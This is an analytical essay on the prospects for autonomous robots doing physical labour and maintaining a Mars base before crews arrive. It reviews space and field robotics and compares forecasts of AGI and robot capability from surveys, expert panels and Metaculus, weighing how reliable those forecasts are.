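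Ingenuity, the helicopter that travelled with Perseverance, also had to fly itself, because radio signals take too long to travel between Earth and Mars for a pilot to control it remotely. NASA had hoped for up to five flights, and the helicopter made 72 between April 2021 and January 2024. On the last flight, it came down over smooth sand, where its navigation camera had few features to track, and damaged its rotor blades. A technician could have replaced the blades, but no person or robot on Mars was available to do it, so the mission ended.

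Machines on Mars have had much more trouble handling things. Perseverance drills into rock and seals the samples in tubes, but it follows sequences that engineers wrote and rehearsed on Earth, using tools and tubes designed to work together. Its first sampling attempt, in August 2021, produced an empty tube because the rock crumbled. When part of Curiosity's drill mechanism failed in December 2016, engineers took about a year and a half to find another way to drill with the same hardware.

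The closest thing to the 200-correction repair was the attempt to get the InSight lander's probe into the ground. The probe was supposed to hammer itself up to five metres deep, but the soil didn't grip it firmly enough. For almost two years the team tried to help by pressing on the soil and the probe with the scoop on the lander's arm, sending commands and waiting for pictures. They gave up in January 2021. A person there with a spade could probably have found out in an afternoon whether the probe would ever work.

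Nearly all successful autonomous work on Mars has been navigation. Physical handling has been almost entirely scripted sampling, and no machine on Mars has taken another apart and repaired it.

### Humanoids built for space

NASA has been developing humanoids for this kind of work for decades. Robonaut 2, which it built with General Motors, reached the International Space Station in 2011 as a torso with two arms and jointed fingers. It flipped switches on a practice panel, measured airflow and wiped handrails while people supervised. In 2014 astronauts fitted it with legs for climbing around the station. It then developed electrical faults that the crew couldn't permanently fix, and NASA brought it back to Earth in 2018. On Mars, it would have neither a trained crew in the same room nor a workshop 400 km away.

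Valkyrie, a NASA humanoid about 1.9 metres tall, has never gone to space. NASA built it for the DARPA Robotics Challenge, where it scored no points in the 2013 trials, and later placed copies with universities. In 2017 NASA ran a contest in which teams programmed a simulated Valkyrie to align a communications dish, repair a solar array and find a leak at a Martian base after a dust storm. These are the right jobs for a test of level 4, but the teams did them in a simulator and knew in advance what kinds of fault to expect. In 2023 a Valkyrie went to Australia, where the energy company Woodside tested it as a caretaker for offshore sites that people seldom visit.

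Russia sent a humanoid called Skybot F-850 to the space station for about two weeks in 2019. Its developers decided afterwards that the design didn't suit space, partly because long legs are no use on a spacewalk.

These robots predate robot foundation models, so their record is weak evidence about what a humanoid with modern AI could do. It is better evidence about maintenance, since Robonaut 2's hands attracted most of the attention but an electrical fault ended its work.

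### Hostile places on Earth

Companies already use machines where they would rather not send people, and very few of those machines look human.

In Western Australia's iron mines, large fleets of driverless trucks carry ore, and controllers supervise them from Perth, up to 1,500 km away. The mines keep other traffic out of the trucks' way or track it closely. Human mechanics still service and repair the trucks on site.

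Pilots on a ship steer deep-sea vehicles through a cable that carries power and video with almost no delay. Oil companies give their underwater valves standard handles and sockets that suit the vehicles' grippers, which was easier than building a robot with human hands.

Remote handling can be slow even with a good connection. At Fukushima Daiichi, the Japanese nuclear plant that melted down in 2011, radiation has damaged cameras and disabled robots. In November 2024 its operators used a long extendable pipe with a gripper to bring out the first piece of melted fuel, about 0.7 grams of an estimated 880 tonnes.

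PLATO, an automated observatory on the high Antarctic plateau, may be the best comparison for extreme cold. In 2008 it ran unattended for about 200 days, through some of the coldest weather on Earth. Its designers put the engines and electronics in insulated containers and left almost nothing that would need handling. An expedition returned the following summer to service it.

All these operations depend on a fast connection, a mechanic who can get to the machine, or both. A robot working alone on Mars would have neither. The lesson of designing equipment for the machines that will maintain it still applies, and is much easier to follow in a new Martian base than in an old building on Earth.

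### The plan to send Optimus

In March 2025, Musk promised that SpaceX's Starship rocket would leave for Mars at the end of 2026 carrying Tesla's Optimus robot, according to Reuters' *Starship, carrying Tesla's bot, set for Mars by end-2026* (2025). People might land as early as 2029, though Musk thought 2031 more likely. TRT World's *Mission impossible* (2025) reports that two months later the odds of leaving in 2026 were "50-50", with 2028 as the next chance. Musk had already missed the dates set in 2016, which were 2022 for cargo and 2024 for a crew.

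By August 2025, SpaceX was describing a more modest first attempt. Reporter.gr's *Η επόμενη μέρα για τη Starship* (2025), which summarises a Space.com article, quotes company spokesman Dan Huot on the plan to land stripped-down ships without legs in 2026, only to prove they could reach Mars. Optimus would follow in the 2028–29 window to do heavy work on the surface.

In February 2026 Musk said that SpaceX had shifted its focus to building a "self-growing city" on the Moon, which could take less than ten years. SpaceX would start building a Mars city in about five to seven years, according to Reuters' *SpaceX to prioritise building 'self-growing city' on Moon, says Musk* (2026), which would mean between 2031 and 2033. CNN reports that Musk expects the Mars city to take more than 20 years.

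Starship first reached orbit in September, and on 14 November SpaceX caught the returning ship with the arms of its launch tower after 14 orbits. But Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Catches a Starship*, points out that the company hasn't yet shown it can refuel a ship in space, which Starship needs for both the Moon and Mars. Greenwood (2026), in *What Elon Musk's SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions*, writes that the catch doesn't prove the same ship can fly again. Dreier (2026), in *Starship's triumph and Vulcan's failure*, notes that the ship's only system for releasing cargo in space is custom-made for Starlink satellites. A Mars ship would need different equipment to lower robots to the ground.

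Optimus won't leave for Mars in 2026, because these steps are still outstanding and the launch window is nearly over. The 2028–29 window is the earliest remaining chance, but SpaceX planned to use it for Optimus before the company turned to the Moon. If the robots go only when construction starts, 2031 or 2033 is more likely. Jones (2026), in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*, also reports that Starship still has to demonstrate major capabilities before it can fly complete missions to the Moon or Mars.

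The robot may not be ready for the first of these windows either. Even if Tesla starts delivering Optimus to other companies around the end of 2027, as Musk expects, customers will have used it for only about a year by the 2028–29 window, less than half the time it would have to last on Mars. SpaceX could still send a few as a demonstration. Landing a humanoid that could walk down a ramp and pick up a rock would be a remarkable achievement in rocketry, but weak evidence that the robot could maintain a life-support plant.

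The turn to the Moon means that robots could be useful with much weaker AI, because an operator on Earth would wait only 2.6 seconds to see the result of each movement. The repair that requires 80 hours of waiting on Mars would require nine minutes on the Moon. Musk says ships can leave for the Moon every ten days and arrive in two, so a robot that wore out after a month would be expensive but replaceable. The Moon has difficulties of its own, including two-week nights and no air, but it would still be a sensible place to find out which parts of a humanoid fail first.

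### Alternatives to an android

Digging hardly needs a human body, although Dick's colonists get androids as field hands. Specialised machines could do much of the work of building a base, such as moving soil, levelling ground and laying cable. A light digger in low gravity tends to push itself away from the ground, so a humanoid with a shovel would have to brace itself for every stroke. NASA's experimental excavator RASSOR has rotating drums at both ends that dig in opposite directions, so the forces largely cancel out.

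Specialised machines still break down, and somebody has to fix them, as mechanics do for the driverless trucks in Australia. One way round this is to send spares instead of a repairer. Suppose a life-support plant has only a 50% chance of running for 26 months without repair. With four identical plants, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%

and with seven it is about 99%. If Starship works as SpaceX intends, carrying seven may be easier than building a robot that can repair one. The calculation assumes that the plants fail independently, though, and a design flaw or a long dust storm could stop all seven. A repairer is most valuable for the problems nobody foresaw, since spares with the same fault are no help against those.

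People could also steer robots from orbit around Mars. The delay is about a tenth of a second from a high orbit that keeps a ship above the same point on the surface. In 2019 the astronaut Luca Parmitano tested the idea from the space station, steering a rover in the Netherlands and feeling the forces on its gripper through a joystick, with a delay of just under a second. An orbiting crew wouldn't need a ship that could land and take off again, but they would still need supplies for a long trip. The astronomer Chris Impey told TRT World that a Mars mission takes at least two years, and called the amount of food, water, oxygen and fuel "prodigious". Sending people that far just to stay in orbit would be hard to justify unless landing them was much more dangerous.

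People on the surface are the only option here that can already do level-3 work, but they are expensive and have to wear stiff pressurised gloves outdoors. Someone inside the base could steer robots outside with no noticeable delay, and go out only when the robots got stuck. The robots would then need good bodies and hands but not much judgement. If people are going to Mars anyway, this arrangement requires the least from AI.

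It can't cover the time before the crew arrives. A cautious mission would send the life-support plant one launch window ahead, so that people left Earth only after the plant was known to work. If both trips take six months, the plant has to run for 26 months before the crew arrives. That is the strongest practical reason to want level-4 machines on Mars.

### When a human shape would be useful

Even then, the machine might not have to look like a person. A robot that can do many jobs is worth more on Mars than on Earth. If a base had 40 different maintenance jobs, each taking an hour a month, 40 specialised machines would stand idle more than 99% of the time, and each would need its own spare parts. One general-purpose robot could do all the jobs in 40 hours a month. A human helper could do them on Earth, but would cost far more on Mars.

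This argument supports good hands and strong arms but gives little reason for legs or a head. The designers of a new base can leave out stairs, keep the floors level and put standard handles on everything, as oil companies did with their underwater valves. A heavy wheeled machine with two arms could then do most of the work. It would fall over less often than a humanoid and have more room for a battery and more weight to hold it in place while it pulled on a spanner.

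Legs would help on rubble, on ladders and in doorways with a raised sill. A fully human shape would be most useful where engineers have designed the rooms and tools for people. NASA gave Robonaut 2 human-like hands so that it could use the same tools as astronauts. A Martian base awaiting its first crew would be a similar case, because its hatches, cupboards and valves would be at human height.

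## When forecasters expect general physical labour by machines, and how far to trust them

Cotra and Lee disagree by about 40 years on when machines could do without people altogether. Surveys, expert panels and forecasting websites have collected forecasts from thousands of other people, but these are hard to compare because the questions differ. Some of the best-known questions are only about desk work, and those that include physical work range from assembling a model car to doing every job in the economy.

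### Forecasts of desk work

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks scientists, economists, policy researchers and company staff questions about AI every month. It also surveys members of the public and **superforecasters**, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's April and May answers about artificial general intelligence (AGI). To count as AGI, a commercially available system must meet two conditions.

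- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave only an 80% chance. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' overall probability of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. For an overall chance of 50%, the probability in their conditional forecast has to reach 62.5%. That falls about halfway between their median of 2050 and their 75% date of 2065, or around 2057. (Combining medians like this is only approximate.)

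The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, expects AI to take over desk work much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters thought in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development a lot. A company has one when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which can automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028.

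METR's report on Anthropic influenced them most. They calculate from it that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive model, the chance of this happening by November was below 4%. They then projected the date of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways. Extrapolating the quality of AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, and extrapolating staff estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's figure, gave February 2027. Most of these methods depend on evidence from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

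Anthropic's redactions also make that evidence hard to check. Even Cotra, who is alarmed by the report, says the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time* (thezvi), Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks people who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier.

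The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved later and then earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Three months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Other forecasters moved their dates in the same directions. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks 15 people and groups who have repeatedly published forecasts of when machines could do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. Most of them moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. Several then moved them later during 2025, and everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again. The author admits that the definition fits some of the 15 only loosely.

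The author also notes that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next update. Someone who expects next month's news to bring the date forward should bring it forward today. None of these forecasts requires a machine to handle physical objects. They are useful as a record of how experts read the latest evidence, but a date that has moved by years within months could easily do so again.

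### What AI researchers say about all work

The largest surveys do include physical work. AI Impacts, a research group, has asked people who publish at leading AI conferences about two milestones.

- **High-level machine intelligence** exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- **Full automation of labour** is possible when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

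Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not employers adopt it. They are also stricter than general labour capability, which requires only that machines match a competent worker, at any cost.

AI Impacts asks some researchers for the probability that a milestone will arrive within 10, 20 or 50 years, and others for the number of years until the probability reaches 10%, 50% or 90%. It fits a smooth curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and takes the date at which the average reaches 50%. Suppose three researchers gave a milestone a 90%, 45% and 15% chance of arriving by 2047. The average is 50%, so the group's date would be 2047, even though two of the three think it will probably take longer.

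| Survey | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. Machines should therefore be able to do every occupation no later than they can do every task, yet in every survey the researchers predicted it would happen about a lifetime later. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody had to reconcile the contradictory forecasts.

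The questions asked before the one about full automation may explain part of the gap. Researchers who answered that question had first considered particular jobs, including lorry driver and surgeon, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date. The phrase "every task" may instead bring to mind short, separate problems like those in AI benchmarks. This framing effect is larger than the disagreement between Cotra and Lee. It suggests that most researchers don't have a settled date in mind, so quoting 2047 without 2116 would be misleading.

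The answers to the two questions differ much less on the earliest plausible dates. In 2023 the researchers gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 10% chance of full automation by 2037. The answers conflict mostly over how long the last and hardest work might take to automate.

In the same survey, the researchers forecast dates for 39 narrower tasks. They put only a few more than ten years away, including physically installing the electrical wiring in a new home, which had a median forecast of about 2040. This task is much closer to level 3 than either of the big milestones is, because an electrician works in a different building on every job.

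The 2023 survey results are getting old, though *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) still cited them in March as the AI researchers' forecast. The researchers answered before robots had tidied kitchens in unfamiliar homes and before language models could do a day's programming. Their forecast date for high-level machine intelligence had already moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, so a new survey might well produce earlier dates.

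### Questions that require a robot

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has asked about AGI since 2020 in a question that includes a physical test. According to the copy of the criteria on Longterm Wiki, the system must show at least once that it can control a robot to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. It must also pass a Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it, and show expertise in many fields.

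Assembling an intricate kit from its instructions is a fair test of manipulation and of the ability to complete a long task. It isn't quite level 3, because the robot can work at a prepared bench with suitable hands, its makers can let it practise on similar kits, and nobody counts the failures.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) had a median forecast of 2040 in October 2022. The median was April 2030 in a copy from February 2025. In June 2026 it was February 2033, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2029 to June 2041. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project blog reported the same median for 4 September.

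So the date moved back by almost three years while language models improved greatly. The robot test may be part of the reason. In June, the median forecast on a Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI, which doesn't include a robot test, was June 2028. But the harder question also has a stricter Turing test, so the robot test can't account for the whole difference between the two forecasts.

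Forecasts of cheap robots have moved the other way. Metaculus forecasters estimate the chance that a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video will be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030. In autumn 2025, two copies of the question showed 42% and 45%. By July 2026 the estimate had risen to 74%, with 112 forecasters. Their reasons for expecting a "yes" include falling Chinese prices, Physical Intelligence's π0.7 and uncertainty about the criteria. A robot that learned a few simple chores from video and often dropped things might qualify, so the 74% is mostly a forecast about price and a basic ability to learn.

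Forecasters have also been asked about a *reliable* general household robot, which is closer to what a customer would want. In October 2025 the Metaculus median was August 2032, and the middle half of the forecast ran from April 2029 to June 2038, which implies roughly a 30% chance before 2030. On Manifold, where people bet play money, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed before January 1st, 2030?* stood at 49% that December. The two groups may have interpreted "reliable" differently.

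The same Metaculus forecasters did not expect a robot that can change a nappy until July 2041, nine years after the household robot. Babies wriggle, and a mistake can hurt them. If the forecasters are right, a robot could be sold as a general household helper long before it could do one of parents' most frequent jobs.

Some newer questions, from a series that Metaculus runs with Epoch AI, set definite jobs.

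- Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer on their own?* had a median of August 2030 in June. Its 19 forecasters expected standard parts to help and millimetre-scale work to cause delays.
- In early December the Metaculus median for general-purpose robots building a small house on their own was August 2032, from 16 forecasters.
- Its 31 forecasters on another question gave an 80% chance that a company or state will launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031.

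Very few people made these forecasts, so one or two new forecasters could shift a median by years. Building a house also seems much harder than housework, yet both have a median of August 2032. This may be because a robot needs to build only one house to count, perhaps of a design it has practised, whereas a household robot must be reliable.

Flat-pack furniture shows how much a forecast depends on its conditions. In November 2025, traders in the Manifold market *Robot assembles IKEA furniture using printed instructions, before 2030?* gave a 40% chance that commercially available robots would be able to open and build most one-person kits. Three months later, Rivière and Denain graded furniture assembly as early research. A robot also qualifies under the market's rules if its makers trained it specifically for this job. If they trained it on every common kit, it would pass without being able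 to assemble anything unfamiliar.

Employment would be a more direct measure of robots replacing people. On Metaculus, 35 forecasters have predicted how the number of Americans working as labourers and movers, jobs made up almost entirely of physical work, will change from its 2025 level. They think robots aren't ready for mass deployment, which supports employment in 2030, but that cheap leasing could reduce it by 2035. Employment also depends on wages, trade and the number of parcels people order, so even a correct forecast wouldn't show exactly what robots could do.

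### The chance of capable robots by 2030

Karger's group, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities and research groups, described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030 and asked how likely each was to match reality best. All three include robots. A capability counts only if AI can do the job as cheaply and reliably as people do today, but it doesn't have to be in use.

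| Scenario | What robots can do | Economists | Superforecasters | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | Unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% | 45.0% | 40.8% |
| Moderate | Do dishes as fast as people; robotaxis drive anywhere people can | 47.4% | 42.4% | 41.0% |
| Rapid | Assist in any home or factory in the world | 14.0% | 12.6% | 18.1% |

The robots in the rapid scenario come close to level 3, but the 14% applies to the whole scenario, in which AI also writes prize-winning books and reduces years of research to months or days. An economist who expects brilliant software but clumsy robots has to choose the scenario that fits best overall. The probability that robots will be able to help in any factory by 2030 could therefore be well below 14%.

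Karger and colleagues collected the answers between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took about eight hours, and only 147 of the 4,866 experts they invited (3%) completed it. They adjusted the economists' results for experience and region, but these adjustments made little difference. They couldn't adjust for any special interest in AI that might have led people to complete such a long survey.

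They also asked what would follow if the rapid scenario came true. The economists expected the share of American adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and the study attributes about half of the decline the experts forecast to AI. Most adults would therefore still be working or looking for work twenty years after robots could help in any factory. Lee and Brooks similarly expect machines to spread slowly after they first work. A reader who expects employers to switch to robots as soon as they are cheap enough would find the forecast decline much too small.

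An earlier version of the scenario question caused a dispute. In 2025 the organisers of the LEAP panel reported that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance and slow progress 28%. Critics objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In it, household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, though slowly and with occasional human help, and panellists had no less advanced scenario to choose. A co-author of the study replied that panellists were choosing the best match, so "slow" also covered slower worlds. Some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true.

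The other, more serious objection was that the organisers had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, which isn't the same as the scenario's probability. A panellist who is certain that AI will progress rapidly, but expects only 60% of the panel to describe it that way, should answer 60%, not 100%. The organisers accepted the point and changed their report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues describe their own figures as probabilities, so this objection applies less to them, but the lack of an option below "slow" still affects those figures.

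### How the 2016 predictions turned out

Most of these forecasts can't be checked for years, but the ten-year horizon of the 2016 survey has now passed. In that survey, researchers estimated when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks. Grace (2017) reports that the median researcher thought AI would more likely than not be able to do either 16 or 28 of them within ten years, depending on how AI Impacts framed the question. Under both framings, the median researcher expected four tasks to take longer, including proving publishable mathematical theorems and doing well in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for university students.

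| Task | Median date in 2016 | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothes-shop worker | about 2022 | Robots can fold, but usually much more slowly |
| Drive a lorry better and more cheaply than a person | 2027 | Driverless lorries work on selected routes |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets with a two-legged robot | about 2028 | A humanoid has beaten the human record over 100 metres |
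| Write a high-school essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | Done by about 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam | about 2050 | Done in 2025 |
| Prove theorems fit for leading mathematics journals | about 2060 | Done |

The researchers badly misjudged the order in which AI would master tasks. They expected robots to fold laundry almost 30 years before AI mastered the Putnam mathematics competition, but AI mastered the Putnam first, decades earlier than they had forecast. They were roughly right about translation, which they expected AI to do as well as a fluent amateur by 2024. AI could write essays sooner than they expected.

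Laundry is the only task in the table whose predicted date has passed without success. The researchers expected success in less than six years, and more than ten have passed. DYNA's napkin-folding robot took about 100 seconds per napkin, and Epoch AI found that robots are still usually much slower than people. The driving and running predictions may still come true on time. Running looks more likely, although 5 km of city streets also tests a robot's battery, cooling and ability to avoid kerbs.

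A shirt is soft and folds differently every time, so the laundry result fits Moravec's paradox. But one late task out of three physical ones is too small a sample to justify doubling every physical forecast.

More recent forecasts have also underestimated progress in software. In April and May, LEAP's experts predicted the longest task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The best model at the time managed 1.5 hours, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the improvement the experts expected over eight months had arrived within three weeks.

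Forecasts of robot manipulation may also have gone from too optimistic to too pessimistic. The 2016 forecasts for laundry were too optimistic, but robots did most of Holson's chores much sooner than he had expected.

### Brooks's dates and Musk's deadlines

Brooks has published dated predictions since January 2018 and reviews them publicly every year. In many of them, he predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. He predicted these dates for robots.

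| Robot | No earlier than |
| --- | --- |
| Gets around almost any American home, including steps and clutter: laboratory demonstration | 2026 |
| The same robot as an expensive product | 2030 |
| The same robot as an affordable product | 2035 |
| Carries a parcel from a van into a house, in regular service | 2028 |
| Gives elderly people physical help with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 |

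In summer 2026 he declared the last two correct 18 months early, because he saw no real progress towards them. He thinks the care robot is "much, much further away". He is probably right that neither will be in regular use by 2028, but calling a forecast early is risky in a field moving this fast. He also wrote that nobody had shown a robot that could get around ordinary cluttered homes. Figure's later test of Helix 2.5 in unfamiliar homes doesn't refute him, because it covered three chores and not stairs or narrow passages. But it does make his 2030 date for an expensive product look less secure than he implies.

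Brooks's record is good on the whole, but he marks his own work and sometimes has to decide whether a watered-down version of a technology counts. A "no earlier than" forecast is also easy to get right if the date is cautious, since "no earlier than 2028" is correct whether the robot arrives in 2029 or 2060. Brooks says his predictions were, if anything, slightly too optimistic.

He admits he didn't foresee how quickly launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would grow. SpaceX had launched it 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later, which he calls a sustained growth rate of 38% a year. Hardware can therefore spread quickly when a single company controls the design and supplies much of the demand itself. Tesla hopes to do the same by using Optimus in its own factories.

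Brooks's newest forecast is that the dexterity of humanoids in actual use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. This is bolder than his earlier forecasts because it could clearly turn out wrong. If he is right, machines will still be unable to do most level-3 work ten years from now, however AI develops.

Musk's deadlines have mostly erred in the opposite direction, by being too early. In April 2024 he told investors that Tesla might be selling Optimus to other companies by the end of 2025, 20 months away. In October 2026 he gave the end of 2027, 14 months away. The predicted wait had shrunk by only six months in 30 months. At that rate, deliveries would begin after another 70 months, in about August 2032.

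Two statements are too few to support a trend, and Tesla now makes several hundred robots a week, which it didn't in 2024. The calculation shows only how much repeated delays can add to a date that sounds close. Independent forecasters already doubted Tesla's plans in autumn 2025. Metaculus users gave an 18% chance that Tesla would be able to mass-produce humanoids by the end of 2027, and their median forecast for sales to American consumers was May 2029. Musk's targets for landing robots on Mars have slipped as well.

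### Which forecasts bear on levels 3 and 4

LEAP's AGI, the superhuman AI researcher and the FutureSearch tracker all concern level 1. They matter for physical work only if better AI quickly makes robots better too. One way to connect the two is to use Cotra's reasoning, which allows about five years for the physical work once AI has taken over AI research. Adding those five years to the AI Futures Project's 2027 gives 2032. But the November evidence is all about software, so it supports only the 2027 date. The five years still depend on how fast companies can improve robot hands, collect data and build factories.

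The forecasts that include physical work are more useful for level 3, although each leaves out something important.

| What machines must do | Forecast | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assemble a model car and pass tests of conversation and knowledge | February 2033 | Unfamiliar places; reliability |
| Be a reliable general household robot | August 2032 | Skilled trades |
| Build a small house | August 2032 | Repeated success on different designs |
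| Wire a new home | about 2040 | Other kinds of work |
| Assist in any home or factory | at most 14% by 2030, for economists | A separate forecast for robots |
| Do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 | Any credit for matching people without beating them |

The first three dates come from Metaculus, whose users choose to forecast on such questions and may be unusually optimistic about technology. The wiring date comes from a 2023 survey of researchers and may now be too late. Together, the dates make the 2030s a reasonable guess for robots that can do some unfamiliar physical jobs in favourable conditions. They are much weaker evidence of when robots will be able to do whatever physical job a stranger asks, because no question in the table covers that range, and a robot that can build a house might be unable to repair a pump.

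None of these questions covers a job that lasts for months without human help. The closest forecast to level 4 is for self-sufficient AI, in the debate between Cotra and Lee. Self-sufficiency requires far more than a Mars base does, since the machines must also make their own chips and increase their numbers. A small base could import chips and spare robots from Earth for decades. Level-4 robots could therefore arrive well before self-sufficient AI, and Lee's median of 2076 applies only to the latter.

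Brooks's 2018 predictions for Mars concern people and rockets. He predicted that nobody on Mars would use cargo landed in advance before 2032, and that there would be no permanent colony before 2036. He now thinks both dates were wildly optimistic. If crews arrive later, robot makers would have more time but fewer customers for a machine that can maintain a life-support plant.

A direct forecast of level 4 would also have to allow for the length of the job. If robots able to run such a plant for 26 months started work in January 2033, nobody would know they had succeeded until March 2035.
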